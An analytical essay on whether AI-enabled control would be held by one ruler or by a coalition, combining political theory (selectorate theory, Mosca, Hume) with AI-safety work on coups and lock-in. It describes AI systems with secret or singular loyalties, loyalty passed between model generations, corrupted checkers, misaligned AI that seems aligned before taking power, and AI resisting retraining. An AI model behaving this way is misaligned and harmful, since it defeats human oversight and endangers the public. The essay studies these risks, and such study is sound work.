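# Whether AI-enabled control would be exercised by a group or by a single ruler

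## What it means to rule alone or as a group

AI-enabled control is control of a state or a larger territory that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that once needed many willing people, such as fighting, policing, collecting taxes, keeping records and running factories. No government has this kind of control today. Researchers who study the possibility mostly worry that it would let a few people rule everyone else. They disagree about whether one person would end up giving all the orders or several would hold power together, each watching the others and able to stop them.

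Political scientists were asking whether dictators rule alone or share power long before AI became part of the question. Jack Paine, a political scientist at Emory University, notes that in some authoritarian regimes a single ruler serves for life and no group or institution can check his decisions, while in many others the ruler shares power, for instance by bringing rivals into the government.

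### A test for who rules

A government's ruling coalition is the group of people whose joint support keeps it in power and who can remove its leader. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) say the usual members are military leaders, the intelligence services and senior officials who could mount a leadership challenge or a coup. Company heads have similarly depended on board members and senior executives.

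A leader rules alone when no ally can veto his orders or remove him, and rule is shared when at least two people or factions can each block the others or help remove them. A veto is anything that makes an order fail, whether or not a constitution provides for it, such as a general keeping his troops in barracks when the leader wants them on the streets.

A ruler's title is a poor guide to whether that person rules alone. Sweden has a king, but under the constitution that took effect in 1975 he neither appoints the prime minister nor signs laws. Augustus, who ruled the Roman Empire from 27 BC, presented himself as first among equals, with no more legal power than his colleagues in each office. The Senate still met and new consuls took office every year, but Augustus commanded most of the legions, and no senator could block or dismiss him.

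Outward behaviour can mislead too, because a power to remove the leader may go unused for years. Benito Mussolini looked like the sole ruler of Italy for most of two decades. Then in July 1943 his own Fascist Grand Council voted against him, and the king dismissed him and had him arrested.

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) formally models this hidden power. A dictator can use his position to gain strength at his allies' expense, and the allies try to deter him by threatening a coup. The dictatorship is "contested" while that threat is credible, and "established" once the dictator has gathered so much power that it no longer is. Under the definition used here, an established dictator comes close to ruling alone, but a contested one shares rule even if he makes nearly every decision himself, because his allies could still depose him. Political scientists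 also call regimes that revolve around one leader "personalist", but that label is looser because it covers some rulers whose allies could overthrow them as a last resort.

### What AI would change

Every government so far has depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can decline to fire, clerks can deliberately lose files, and dock workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need others to serve in the army, staff the administration and keep the economy running. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile Hadshar wrote for the careers-advice organisation, illustrates how many people this can involve with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Anyone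 directing that many people has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

AI systems might do the work of soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers without having to be convinced, and the people they replace would lose their chance to object. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) calls this "coalition substitution". It could begin without a plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation, and that competition will push decision-makers to replace people bit by bit, since those who hold back will lose out to their rivals.

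AI systems will not necessarily obey whoever controls them. Forethought expects considerable pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, especially in the armed forces. It worries that some systems will instead have singular loyalty, obeying one person or a small group above the law and public office, or secret loyalty, serving such people covertly. An army of robots that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the resistance that human soldiers provide, but it would not give any of the ruler's allies their own veto.

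Whether AI favours one ruler or several depends on whom the machines obey. Suppose robots replace the infantry and each general commands his own. Ordinary soldiers lose the power to refuse orders, but the generals keep it, so the ruling coalition survives and has less to fear from below. If every robot answers to the head of state instead, the generals lose that power too. Stead and Hobbs call this further step "unitary leadership", in which AI weakens or displaces the ruling coalition itself and a head of state or a company's leadership carries out its will directly.

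Formal offices could survive all this, but we could learn little from them about who decides. 80,000 Hours imagines the United States putting its AI development under a nine-member Oversight Council. A company called Apex AI holds three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 executives of the two firms steer every major decision, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The nine members formally share rule, but those outside the two firms can vote only on what the executives' systems show them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar scenario in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign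 policy and investment. Neither scenario specifies whether one executive or oligarch could overrule the others, which we would need to know to call the result one-person rule.

### Seizing power, holding it and keeping it

People who ask who would rule after an AI-enabled takeover often conflate three numbers: how many people seize control, how many hold it a year later, and how many hold it in the long run. These numbers can easily differ. In 43 BC, Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus jointly took charge of the Roman state, and all three were still in office a year later. By 30 BC, Lepidus had been forced into retirement, Antony was dead, and Octavian, the future Augustus, ruled alone.

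The number of people who seize power is an especially poor guide to how many are needed to govern, because a seizure can take so few. According to figures from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, cited by 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces that small succeed when other units fail to coordinate against them, but governing the country afterwards requires a great many people to accept the result.

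With advanced AI, governing might require fewer people than seizing power. Forethought describes a coup leader who starts with human supporters and then replaces all of them, "including their closest allies", with loyal AI systems. A group would have seized power, but its leader would rule alone, so the number of conspirators would not show how many people would end up ruling. On this account, the danger to the allies comes after the coup succeeds, when the leader can use the state's resources to replace them.

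The long run matters more here than in an ordinary dictatorship because of lock-in, where some feature of the future, such as who rules, becomes very unlikely to change. Authoritarian governments have ended when leaders aged and died, when foreign powers intervened or when citizens rebelled. Longview Philanthropy suggests that a global regime built on advanced AI could resist all of these. Stead and Hobbs accordingly treat entrenchment as a separate part of their definition, in addition to gaining power and using it to disempower most people. If lock-in is possible, rule by one person or by a group could last for a very long time if it is in place when lock-in begins. An early struggle among the victors, even one that seems minor at the time, might therefore permanently decide who rules.

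The number of rulers also depends on the territory considered. Forethought's report concerns the seizure of a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a post introducing the report, adds that similar dynamics might let someone take over the world, and that the best strategy might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. 80,000 Hours is more cautious about the step from one country to the world, since no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. A person could rule one country alone and still have to bargain with the rulers of others. Five such rulers, each able to block the rest, would share rule of the world.

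### How few is "a few"

Writers on AI also differ on how few people must hold power for it to count as concentrated. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some people worry mostly about one person or a small number in power, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands, and that the field has no consensus yet.

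| Source | Who holds power | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A very small group, or just one person | A state |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people | Humanity's future |
| Stead and Hobbs | A single actor or a small group of actors | A majority of people, with no way to contest or reverse it |
| 80,000 Hours | A "handful" of people | All the important decisions about the future |
| Longview Philanthropy | A small group | The lives of everyone else, durably |
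| Wider view reported by Hadshar | Hundreds or thousands of people | Everyone else, without checks |

Whether power counts as extremely concentrated can depend on the threshold used. Suppose a head of government and eleven allies control a country through AI systems, and the allies can vote him out. Power there is extremely concentrated if the threshold is fewer than 25 people, but not if it is one-person rule, because the allies can remove him. An unchecked party elite of two thousand would count only under the broadest definition.

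The thresholds are also nested, so an estimate for one cannot be used for another. If one person rules, then fewer than 25 people rule. The chance of rule by fewer than 25 is therefore at least as large as the chance of rule by one, but the first estimate does not separate the chance of a single ruler from the chance of a group of, say, six. A headcount is not enough to identify a single ruler either, because in a group of twenty, all may hold power or one may rule and the other nineteen may be subordinates. Only the test of veto and removal can distinguish these cases.

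The word "actor" raises a different problem, because an actor may be a company or a whole state. One company could rule the world and still be run by a board whose members disagree. 80,000 Hours considers the case of one country or company with more political power than everyone else combined. A handful of individuals would then make the decisions only if the actor was already highly centralised or a later power grab made it so.

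The threshold also affects which dangers look most urgent. Hadshar discusses an argument that a single dictator is especially bad because one person may have very idiosyncratic values or never reflect on them. If that is right, she writes, deliberate power grabs look like the most important route, because it is hard for one person to end up with all the power without them. Someone who worries about an unchecked class of thousands has more reason to watch economic forces, which could empower such a class without anyone intending it.

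### Three views of the outcome

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed selectorate theory, a general account of how leaders stay in office, with colleagues. They argue that no leader rules alone and that every leader must keep some group of supporters content.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say in the Forethought report that advanced AI could end this dependence and let one person rule without any human allies. Stead and Hobbs also take this possibility seriously.

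Sources more often describe a future in which a small group holds control together than argue in detail that this would happen. 80,000 Hours imagines company executives steering a council, and nonplus counts an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company as one of the two largest routes to control by fewer than 25 people.

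## The view that every ruler depends on a coalition

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's claim that no leader rules alone is much older than their theory. In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Of the First Principles of Government* why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the governed could always overpower their governors, so a government depends entirely on what people believe about it. He thought this was true of even the harshest tyrannies. A Roman emperor or a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

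Hume argued that neither fear nor the hope of reward could replace this belief. One man can physically harm only a few people, so anyone who fears a tyrant mostly fears what others will do on his orders. Similarly, people count on a reward from a ruler only if they already expect him to hold power. The guards Hume mentioned did sometimes turn against their rulers. Officers of Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, and in 1250 Egypt's Mamluks, who were slave soldiers, killed their sultan and soon took the throne.

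The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, in *Elementi di scienza politica* (1896), thought modern societies were too large for one man to govern alone. In a tribe of fifty or a hundred, the strongest and most cunning man can easily impose himself on the others. In a society of millions, he cannot physically impose himself on everyone, and hundreds of people will be potentially as able and energetic as he is. He therefore needs a class of people to enforce his orders. Mosca argued that such a class can dominate a much larger population because its members act together, while everyone else faces them one at a time. The ruler can punish any individual member, but he cannot fight the whole class, and if he destroyed it he would have to create another.

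Mosca argues in *On the Ruling Class* (1939), an extract from the English translation of the same book, that ruling classes decline once the services they provide stop mattering. The Roman aristocracy declined when it was no longer the only source of senior officers and provincial governors, and the Venetian aristocracy when its nobles stopped commanding galleys. New wealth and new knowledge bring different people to power. On this account, AI could end the power of generals and civil servants and still leave the ruler dependent on others, if he then needed a new group such as the people who build and maintain the machines.

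In *Oligarchy* (1966), an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels studied organisations that tried hard not to have rulers. Italian farm workers' leagues at first elected a leader only if he won four-fifths of the votes, and he needed written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Many English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. The leagues and unions abandoned these arrangements as the work came to require legal knowledge, bookkeeping and skill in public speaking. From 1906 the German socialists ran a school in Berlin to train their officials, and control passed from members' meetings to committees of salaried experts. Michels concluded that organisation leads to oligarchy.

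Michels's evidence explains why thousands of members end up obeying a few officials, but not whether one official could do without the others. Part of the mechanism does, however, apply to a dictator running a large state. Michels observed that as an organisation grows, its duties become too numerous and specialised for anyone to take in at a glance, so its executives have to divide the work among themselves.

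Aristotle classified governments by whether one person, a few or many ruled. According to American Foreign Relations' *Elitism*, a reference article, Mosca, Michels and the economist Vilfredo Pareto rejected this scheme. They thought every government was rule by a few, because no one could rule alone and majority rule was impossible.

### Selectorate theory

These writers explained why a ruler needs supporters, but not how many he needs or what he must give them. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow addressed both questions in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the main statement of selectorate theory.

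Their model starts with a leader who controls some revenue, R. The selectorate, S, is the pool of people from whom a leader could draw supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group of them whose support would keep him in office. In a democracy, S is roughly the electorate, and W may be about half of it. In a military junta, both might be a few dozen officers. A one-party state with rigged elections can have millions of people in S, at least on paper, but only a small circle of party bosses and security chiefs in W.

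The leader can spend his revenue on private goods, such as cash or import licences, which only the coalition receives, or on public goods, such as roads and courts, which benefit everyone. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend. If he divided $100 million among ten generals, each would get $10 million, which buys a lot of loyalty. If he divided it among ten million voters, each would get $10, and a new hospital would probably please them more. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will provide more public goods and that leaders with small ones will rely on private goods.

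Supporters also have to decide whether to stay. A challenger needs help to win, so he can offer a supporter a great deal to switch sides, but he cannot credibly promise a permanent place in his coalition. Once in power he can choose his coalition from the whole selectorate, so the supporter's chance of belonging to it is about W/S. When W/S is small, a supporter who switches will probably be left out, so supporters stay loyal to their current leader even for modest rewards. They can demand much more when W/S is close to one, because any ruler will probably need the same people.

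A simplified version of the model, with private goods only, shows how large this effect can be. Let g be what the leader pays each supporter every year. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much supporters value next year's money compared with this year's. A supporter who stays receives g every year, and that stream is worth g/(1 − d) to him today. If he switches, the most the challenger can give him this year is an equal share of all the revenue, R/W. In each later year he has a W/S chance of receiving g. He stays if

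g/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (d/(1 − d)) × (W/S) × g.

The leader has no reason to pay more than he must, so he pays the amount that makes the two sides equal:

g = (R/W) × (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S).

Suppose a leader has R = 100 to spend each period and needs a coalition of W = 10, and supporters have a discount factor of d = 0.9. If the leader pays each supporter g per period, staying is worth 10g. Switching to a challenger brings in 10 at once, plus the chance of a place in later coalitions. With a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is worth only 0.09g, so the leader can keep each supporter by paying about 1 per period. With a selectorate of 20, it is worth 4.5g, and the leader has to pay about 1.8.

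| Selectorate (S) | Chance of a later place (W/S) | Paid to each supporter | Paid to all ten | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 89.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 89.0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 18.2 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, everyone in the selectorate is in the coalition, so a supporter who switches sides does not risk losing his place, and the leader has to hand over everything.

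Under the test of veto and removal, all four leaders share rule, because their supporters could bring them down by leaving. Yet the leader in the first row keeps about 90 percent of the revenue. A leader can depend on a coalition and still treat its members as easily replaceable, which may be why some dictators seem to need nobody.

Cutting the number of supporters only slightly reduces the total paid to them. With S fixed at 1,000, reducing W from 100 to 10 and then to 1 lowers the total from 11.0 to 10.1 and then to 10.0. Each remaining supporter receives far more, and the last one receives the whole 10. The full theory also predicts fewer public goods and more corruption as W shrinks, and it predicts that leaders with a small coalition and a large selectorate stay in office longest. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith make keeping the winning coalition as small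 as possible a leader's first rule. Their account implies that rulers would welcome a technology that let them manage with fewer supporters.

None of this describes a leader who needs no supporters. The formula divides by W, so it is undefined when W is zero. Such a leader would pay nothing, rather than the amount slightly below 10 that extending the trend would give, and no defection could remove him.

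The model also assumes that supporters expect to be paid in later years. If they believe that whoever wins will dismiss them next year, d is effectively zero, and each of them demands his full R/W at once. Supporters who expected machines to replace them soon might therefore demand extremely large payments shortly before the ruler stopped needing them.

### Testing the theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* tests its predictions on data from many countries. Nobody can count a winning coalition directly, so the book estimates its size from features of each government, such as whether it was military and how openly it chose its chief executive. Several of these features also go into standard democracy scores, so a critic could reasonably ask whether large coalitions were producing better policies or the measure was just picking up democracy.

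Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone pursued this objection in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008). To separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, *The Logic of Political Survival* had controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that its coalition measure could not predict. Clarke and Stone pointed out that this credits coalition size with everything the two measures have in common, so its estimated effect is the same as if democracy had been left out altogether. When they controlled for the full democracy score instead, most of the book's main findings did not hold up.

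Morrow and his co-authors replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of their method and stopped using that method. Their new tests controlled for the parts of democracy that their coalition measure, W, did not cover. W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. This is a substantial defence, although it depends on which parts of democracy they chose to count separately.

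The dispute is about whether the size of a coalition explains what governments do, and it does not address whether a government could exist without a coalition. Every government in the data had human soldiers and officials, so reanalyzing the data cannot show what would happen to a ruler who had neither.

### What a ruler might still need from other people

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar estimates that oil supplies roughly 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a democracy, while the Gulf states give their people little representation and Equatorial Guinea's ruling family treats the country's income as its own. Norway may have remained democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money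 arrived, or because it relies less on oil.

Rulers funded by oil do not need taxpayers, but they have still depended on their inner circles. In 1964 senior Saudi princes and clerics deposed King Saud and put his brother Faisal on the throne, even though oil paid for the state. A ruler with oil still needs people to guard his palace and run his ministries, whereas AI might do both jobs. The coalition view would then hold only if the ruler still needed something that other people could withhold for long enough to hurt him.

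Computer chips are one thing a ruler might still need from other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print them. A ruler anywhere else cannot get these chips or machines just by giving orders to his own subjects. But the chips he already owns would go on working for years, so a cut-off would weaken him slowly and give him time to bargain, smuggle chips or build factories. The location of the chips would also matter, and Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more countries have the computing power to run AI.

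Electricity is harder to stockpile. In May 1974 loyalist strikers in Northern Ireland, whose supporters controlled much of the power supply, brought down the region's government in two weeks. Data centres depend on power stations, cables and cooling systems that someone has to maintain, and Hadshar notes that manual work is hard to automate. She thinks human labour could even become more valuable for a time, while AI does most office work and people still do the manual work. Workers might use that period to secure stronger institutions, but they would have to do it before capable robots arrived.

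The machines also break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report from Meta, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of them. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, which weakens the case that a ruler would have to keep technicians on good terms. Somebody still had to replace the faulty parts, though. The number of people a ruler would need for such work, and how easily he could replace them, matters more than the number of faults.

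A ruler might also need people if he did not trust his AI systems. The 80,000 Hours profile points out that someone planning to seize power would hesitate to use AI systems that might turn on him. He would want engineers to check them, but the engineers could deceive him. Hadshar describes a similar problem for an army that buys AI from a company far ahead of its rivals. Only the company's systems might be capable enough to examine its products, so the army would have to rely on the company's word. In either case, the people who understand the systems would have some of the power that palace guards once had.

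Rulers also need legal authority. Hume thought that people obey partly because they believe a government has a right to rule, and they may stop believing this of a leader who ignores the courts or parliament. If soldiers or officials are still human, he can lose his position as a result. If AI systems have replaced them, legal authority matters only as far as the systems comply with it. If the systems obeyed the law, any judge or legislature able to declare an order unlawful would have real power. But those institutions could also come to depend on AI, and Hadshar asks how the US Supreme Court will analyse information in ten or twenty years. A court that relied on the ruler's own AI would be as easy to steer as the Oversight Council in Hadshar's scenario.

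Foreign states can also limit a ruler. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and Hadshar argues that the Soviet Union fell partly because visible rivals with a different system outperformed it. A ruler who must keep up with such rivals cannot freely dismiss every capable person who might oppose him. Foreign governments can cut off his supplies or shelter his enemies. They are not part of his coalition in the usual sense, since few of them could vote him out. A global regime would have no foreign rivals.

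Competition among AI developers might make it harder for a company to take power but easier for a head of state. The 80,000 Hours profile gives several reasons why no company may be able to keep a large lead. For example, AI that improves AI might bring only modest gains, or progress might come to depend less on hugely expensive training, which would let more firms compete. A government would then face several strong suppliers, and none of them could take over on its own. But Hadshar describes a head of state buying personally loyal systems from many competing companies, none of which is far ahead. If one refused, he could turn to another. In terms of selectorate theory, the companies would form a large S from which he needed only a small W, so each would have little bargaining power unless they all agreed to refuse.

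### The elites who would lose

Almost everyone who is powerful today would lose from one-person rule, including ministers, generals, billionaires and the heads of rival companies. Hadshar raises this objection herself in the 80,000 Hours profile, where she writes that powerful people will "fight tooth and nail" to keep their positions and counts their interest in doing so among the reasons for optimism. In the interview, the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, notes that such people fund political campaigns and have influence that ordinary workers lack, and asks why they would not stop power from becoming more concentrated while they still could.

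Hadshar answers that people often fail to act on their own interests. She says an existential catastrophe would be bad for elites too, yet they are divided over AI safety and many ignore it. War, unemployment and arguments over the rights of AI systems could distract them from a gradual shift in power. They might also find it hard to see what was happening, because outsiders would not know who had the best models or the most computing power, or what private deals the largest players had made. Ordinary corruption and the permanent loss of their own influence could look much alike at first. Hadshar agrees that elites would fight hard if the danger was obvious and nothing else seemed more urgent.

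Existing checks on power could also be too slow. They developed over centuries to deal with people working at human speed, and Hadshar doubts that they would automatically cope with vast numbers of AI workers. If AI began improving itself very quickly, a takeover might be complete before institutions could respond.

Distraction and secrecy explain a distant billionaire's failure to act better than they explain a close ally's. A defence minister would have good reason to notice if the army's new robots took orders only from the president, and far more to lose than most people. Hadshar's answer is therefore weakest for the ruler's closest allies, who matter most here, unless events move too fast for them to act.

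Her remaining argument is that elites might sell their political power. AI could make owners of capital so rich that the leading players could afford to buy off those able to oppose them, and she worries that many would accept. In selectorate theory, leaders also buy support, but they have to keep paying because their supporters could leave and bring them down. Elites who sold their power would have to trust the ruler to keep paying them after he no longer needed to.

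## The view that AI would let one person rule alone

A ruler who needs nobody's help has no reason to keep paying his supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think advanced AI could put a ruler in that position. Their report, published by Forethought in April 2025, is mainly about how someone might seize a state. It considers AI far more capable than the systems of that year, better than the best human experts at strategy, persuasion and weapons research, and cheap enough to run in millions of copies. They think such AI would make a takeover easier because it could be made loyal to one person, openly or secretly, and because someone could have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

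### Three risk factors

Singular loyalty mostly helps people who already hold high office. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can demand that military AI obey him and describe this as the normal chain of command. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurriedly replaces its soldiers with robots that follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Any president or chief executive has reason to push for obedient systems, even without any thought of seizing power, because such systems are useful in ordinary work.

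Secret loyalty is more useful to someone with no authority over the army, such as the head of an AI company. The army would believe that the systems were its own until he called on them. In 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a prominent AI system, because the work would take a lot of technical effort and someone would probably notice. Hiding one becomes easier as AI takes over the development of AI, because fewer humans see the work and one generation of systems can pass its loyalty on to the next.

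A person has exclusive access when he, alone or with a few others, can use much more capable AI than everyone else. Companies already use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the authors expect them to hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer. Rising costs could also leave fewer companies building the most advanced AI. The authors think people could keep one another in check if everyone had equally good systems.

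The report combines all three in a fictional story about Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these make later systems secretly loyal to him too. The armed forces adopt them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves turns the army's robots on the White House and declares himself head of state. He has no human partners, so he rules alone from the first day.

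### Replacing the closest allies

Most people who seize power have partners. The report's most important claim on this question is that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI, which would turn a group's victory into one-person rule.

Dictators have always been able to get rid of particular allies. Stalin had much of the Soviet high command shot or imprisoned in the late 1930s, but he then had to promote and depend on other officers. This fits Mosca's point that a ruler who destroyed his ruling class would have to create another. The point would not apply to a ruler who replaced that class with machines that obeyed him unconditionally, since they would not become a new class with its own interests.

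In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how this might happen gradually. A president with a loyal robot army starts to ignore the limits on his power. He uses AI to replace people who don't do exactly what he wants, and he dismisses or jails anyone who openly refuses. Allies who comply could keep their jobs for years. Under the test of veto and removal, he would still rule alone, because his orders would be carried out whether or not his allies agreed.

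*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could protect a government from internal rebellion. It divides these rebellions into two kinds. In one, essential supporters such as the army or the security forces carry out a coup, or stand aside when they could have stopped one. In the other, the rebels defeat the supporters who fight for the government. The paper argues that coups by essential supporters would become impossible if AI systems that share the government's goals did all the critical work. To rule out the second kind of rebellion, the government would also have to be much stronger than its population.

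The Grand Council's vote and the king's decision ended Mussolini's rule because Italian police officers were willing to arrest him. If machines that obeyed Mussolini had done the officers' work, the vote and the decision would not have removed him from power.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that such a government is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They also don't assume it would serve one person. One of their examples is an institution that always does what a particular group would have wanted.

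### The argument in four premises

Together, the two works suggest an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of a ruler's allies and of the people those allies command, and the state uses them for it.
2. The systems do what the ruler tells them, without refusing or pursuing aims of their own.
3. The ruler has them in place before his allies act to stop him.
4. The systems take orders from him alone, not from several people.

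If all four are true, no human ally can block or remove the ruler. This holds even if he doesn't want his allies gone, as long as he can manage without them.

### Whether AI can do the allies' work

AI companies are an early test because they use their own systems heavily. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3 percent of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures of 80 to 90 percent. But AI worked almost alone, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, on only 11.9 percent of the requests to merge new code. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core parts.

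The second pair of figures is more relevant to whether a leader could do without his staff. A laboratory head who dismissed all his engineers that autumn would have lost the people who directed nearly 90% of the work.

AI seems to have sped up Google DeepMind's work. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, is a major factor in recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said humans would keep overseeing it. But this oversight is company policy, and a leader who wanted to get rid of his engineers could abandon it once the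 systems were good enough.

A ruler's allies also persuade people, plan strategy and do physical work. A general has to win over his officers, and a party boss has to judge which concessions will prevent a split. On AXRP in 2025, Davidson said that AI had become persuasive sooner than he expected, and recalled a Reddit experiment in which AI-written comments ranked near the top when compared with human ones. He expected AI to take longer to get good at strategic planning than at coding or mathematics, because the quality of a political plan cannot be checked quickly and automatically. Replacing people in physical work would require robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though the robots of 2025 could not do everything a person can.

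Davidson also argues that seizing power would not require full automation. In a constitutional crisis, a loyal minority of the armed systems might be enough if the rest did nothing. A takeover could therefore happen earlier, but the leader would still need people to run everything he had not automated, as well as the chips, electricity and repairs that any ruler with AI depends on. For a time, he would have a ruling coalition like any other dictator.

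### Whether the machines would obey

Forethought expects pressure for military AI to follow the law, but American law might not settle whom the AI should obey. Davidson says on AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but that the framers didn't foresee robot soldiers. He isn't confident that the text would forbid an army of robots that simply obeyed the president.

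The AI systems might also have aims of their own. AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. A leader who knew that his AI was misaligned would be foolish to give it control of an army. If it only seemed aligned, he might use it to take power, and Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power itself. His human allies would not get their veto back in that case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly conclude that if nobody solves alignment and companies keep building more capable AI, the likely long-run result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

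An AI system could also do most of what the ruler asked and openly refuse the rest. It might run the tax office and guard the borders but decline to imprison his critics. He would then have to bargain with it, give up some of his plans or find people to do the jobs it refused. A system that could block his orders would have a veto, as generals have had, and if it could also remove him, he would stay in power only as long as it allowed.

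The AI's bargaining power would depend on whether the ruler could change it. If he could retrain it overnight or switch to another supplier's system, its refusal would be a nuisance. If it ran the army and could resist retraining, he would be in a much weaker position than a king with a disobedient general because, unlike the king, he could not promote another officer as a replacement.

The engineers who build, instruct and check the systems could also make them loyal to the engineers instead of the ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways AI could take over the checking. Developers could test systems in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their reasoning directly. Many copies could vote on a difficult decision, and a fresh copy could review the work of one that had been running for years.

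These methods reduce the number of people a ruler must trust, but the ruler still has to trust whoever built the first checkers. An engineer who corrupted those checkers could corrupt everything they later approved. This is a strong objection to the idea that a sitting president could easily make himself sole ruler. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that one person could rule alone, because the engineer might become the sole ruler instead. In Forethought's story, Reeves controls the machines, not the president.

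### Whether the allies would act in time

The report concedes that full automation "won't happen overnight". Until it is complete, the leader needs helpers, and they can work out what will happen to them afterwards. A general who watches robots replace the infantry has good reason to expect that they will replace generals too. While his troops still follow him, he can refuse to cooperate, join the leader's rivals or demand control of some of the robots. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because the helpers know the most about the leader's plans and have the most power to stop them.

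Helpers might still wait too long to resist if they overestimate the chance that the leader will keep them on. Suppose a general values his position at 100 if he keeps it and at nothing if he loses it. If he moves against the leader now, he has a 40 percent chance of winning, so resisting is worth 40. Waiting is worth 100 times the chance that the leader will keep him on. The real chance is 10 percent, so he ought to resist, but if he believes it is 60 percent, he waits. A year later, robots have taken over most of his command, and his chance of winning has fallen to 5 percent. Even if he now learns the real chance of being kept on, he does better to keep waiting, which is worth 10, than to resist, which is worth 5.

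| | Worth of resisting | Worth of waiting, as he sees it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, if he judges his prospects correctly | 40 | 10 | Resists |
| Now, if he overrates his prospects | 40 | 60 | Waits |
| A year later, knowing the truth | 5 | 10 | Waits |

The general might overrate his prospects for several reasons. If the leader first replaces only people who defy him, those who comply may think they are safe. Each step can have an innocent purpose, such as keeping up with a foreign army. The leader may also have hidden how good his systems are, and an AI system that an ally consults for advice might be secretly loyal to the leader. By the time the last few helpers see that they are next, they may have lost the colleagues who could have resisted with them.

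Rapid change would make these mistakes more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people still think and institutions still meet at their usual pace. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. A cabinet with only a weekend to recognise a takeover might well fail to recognise it.

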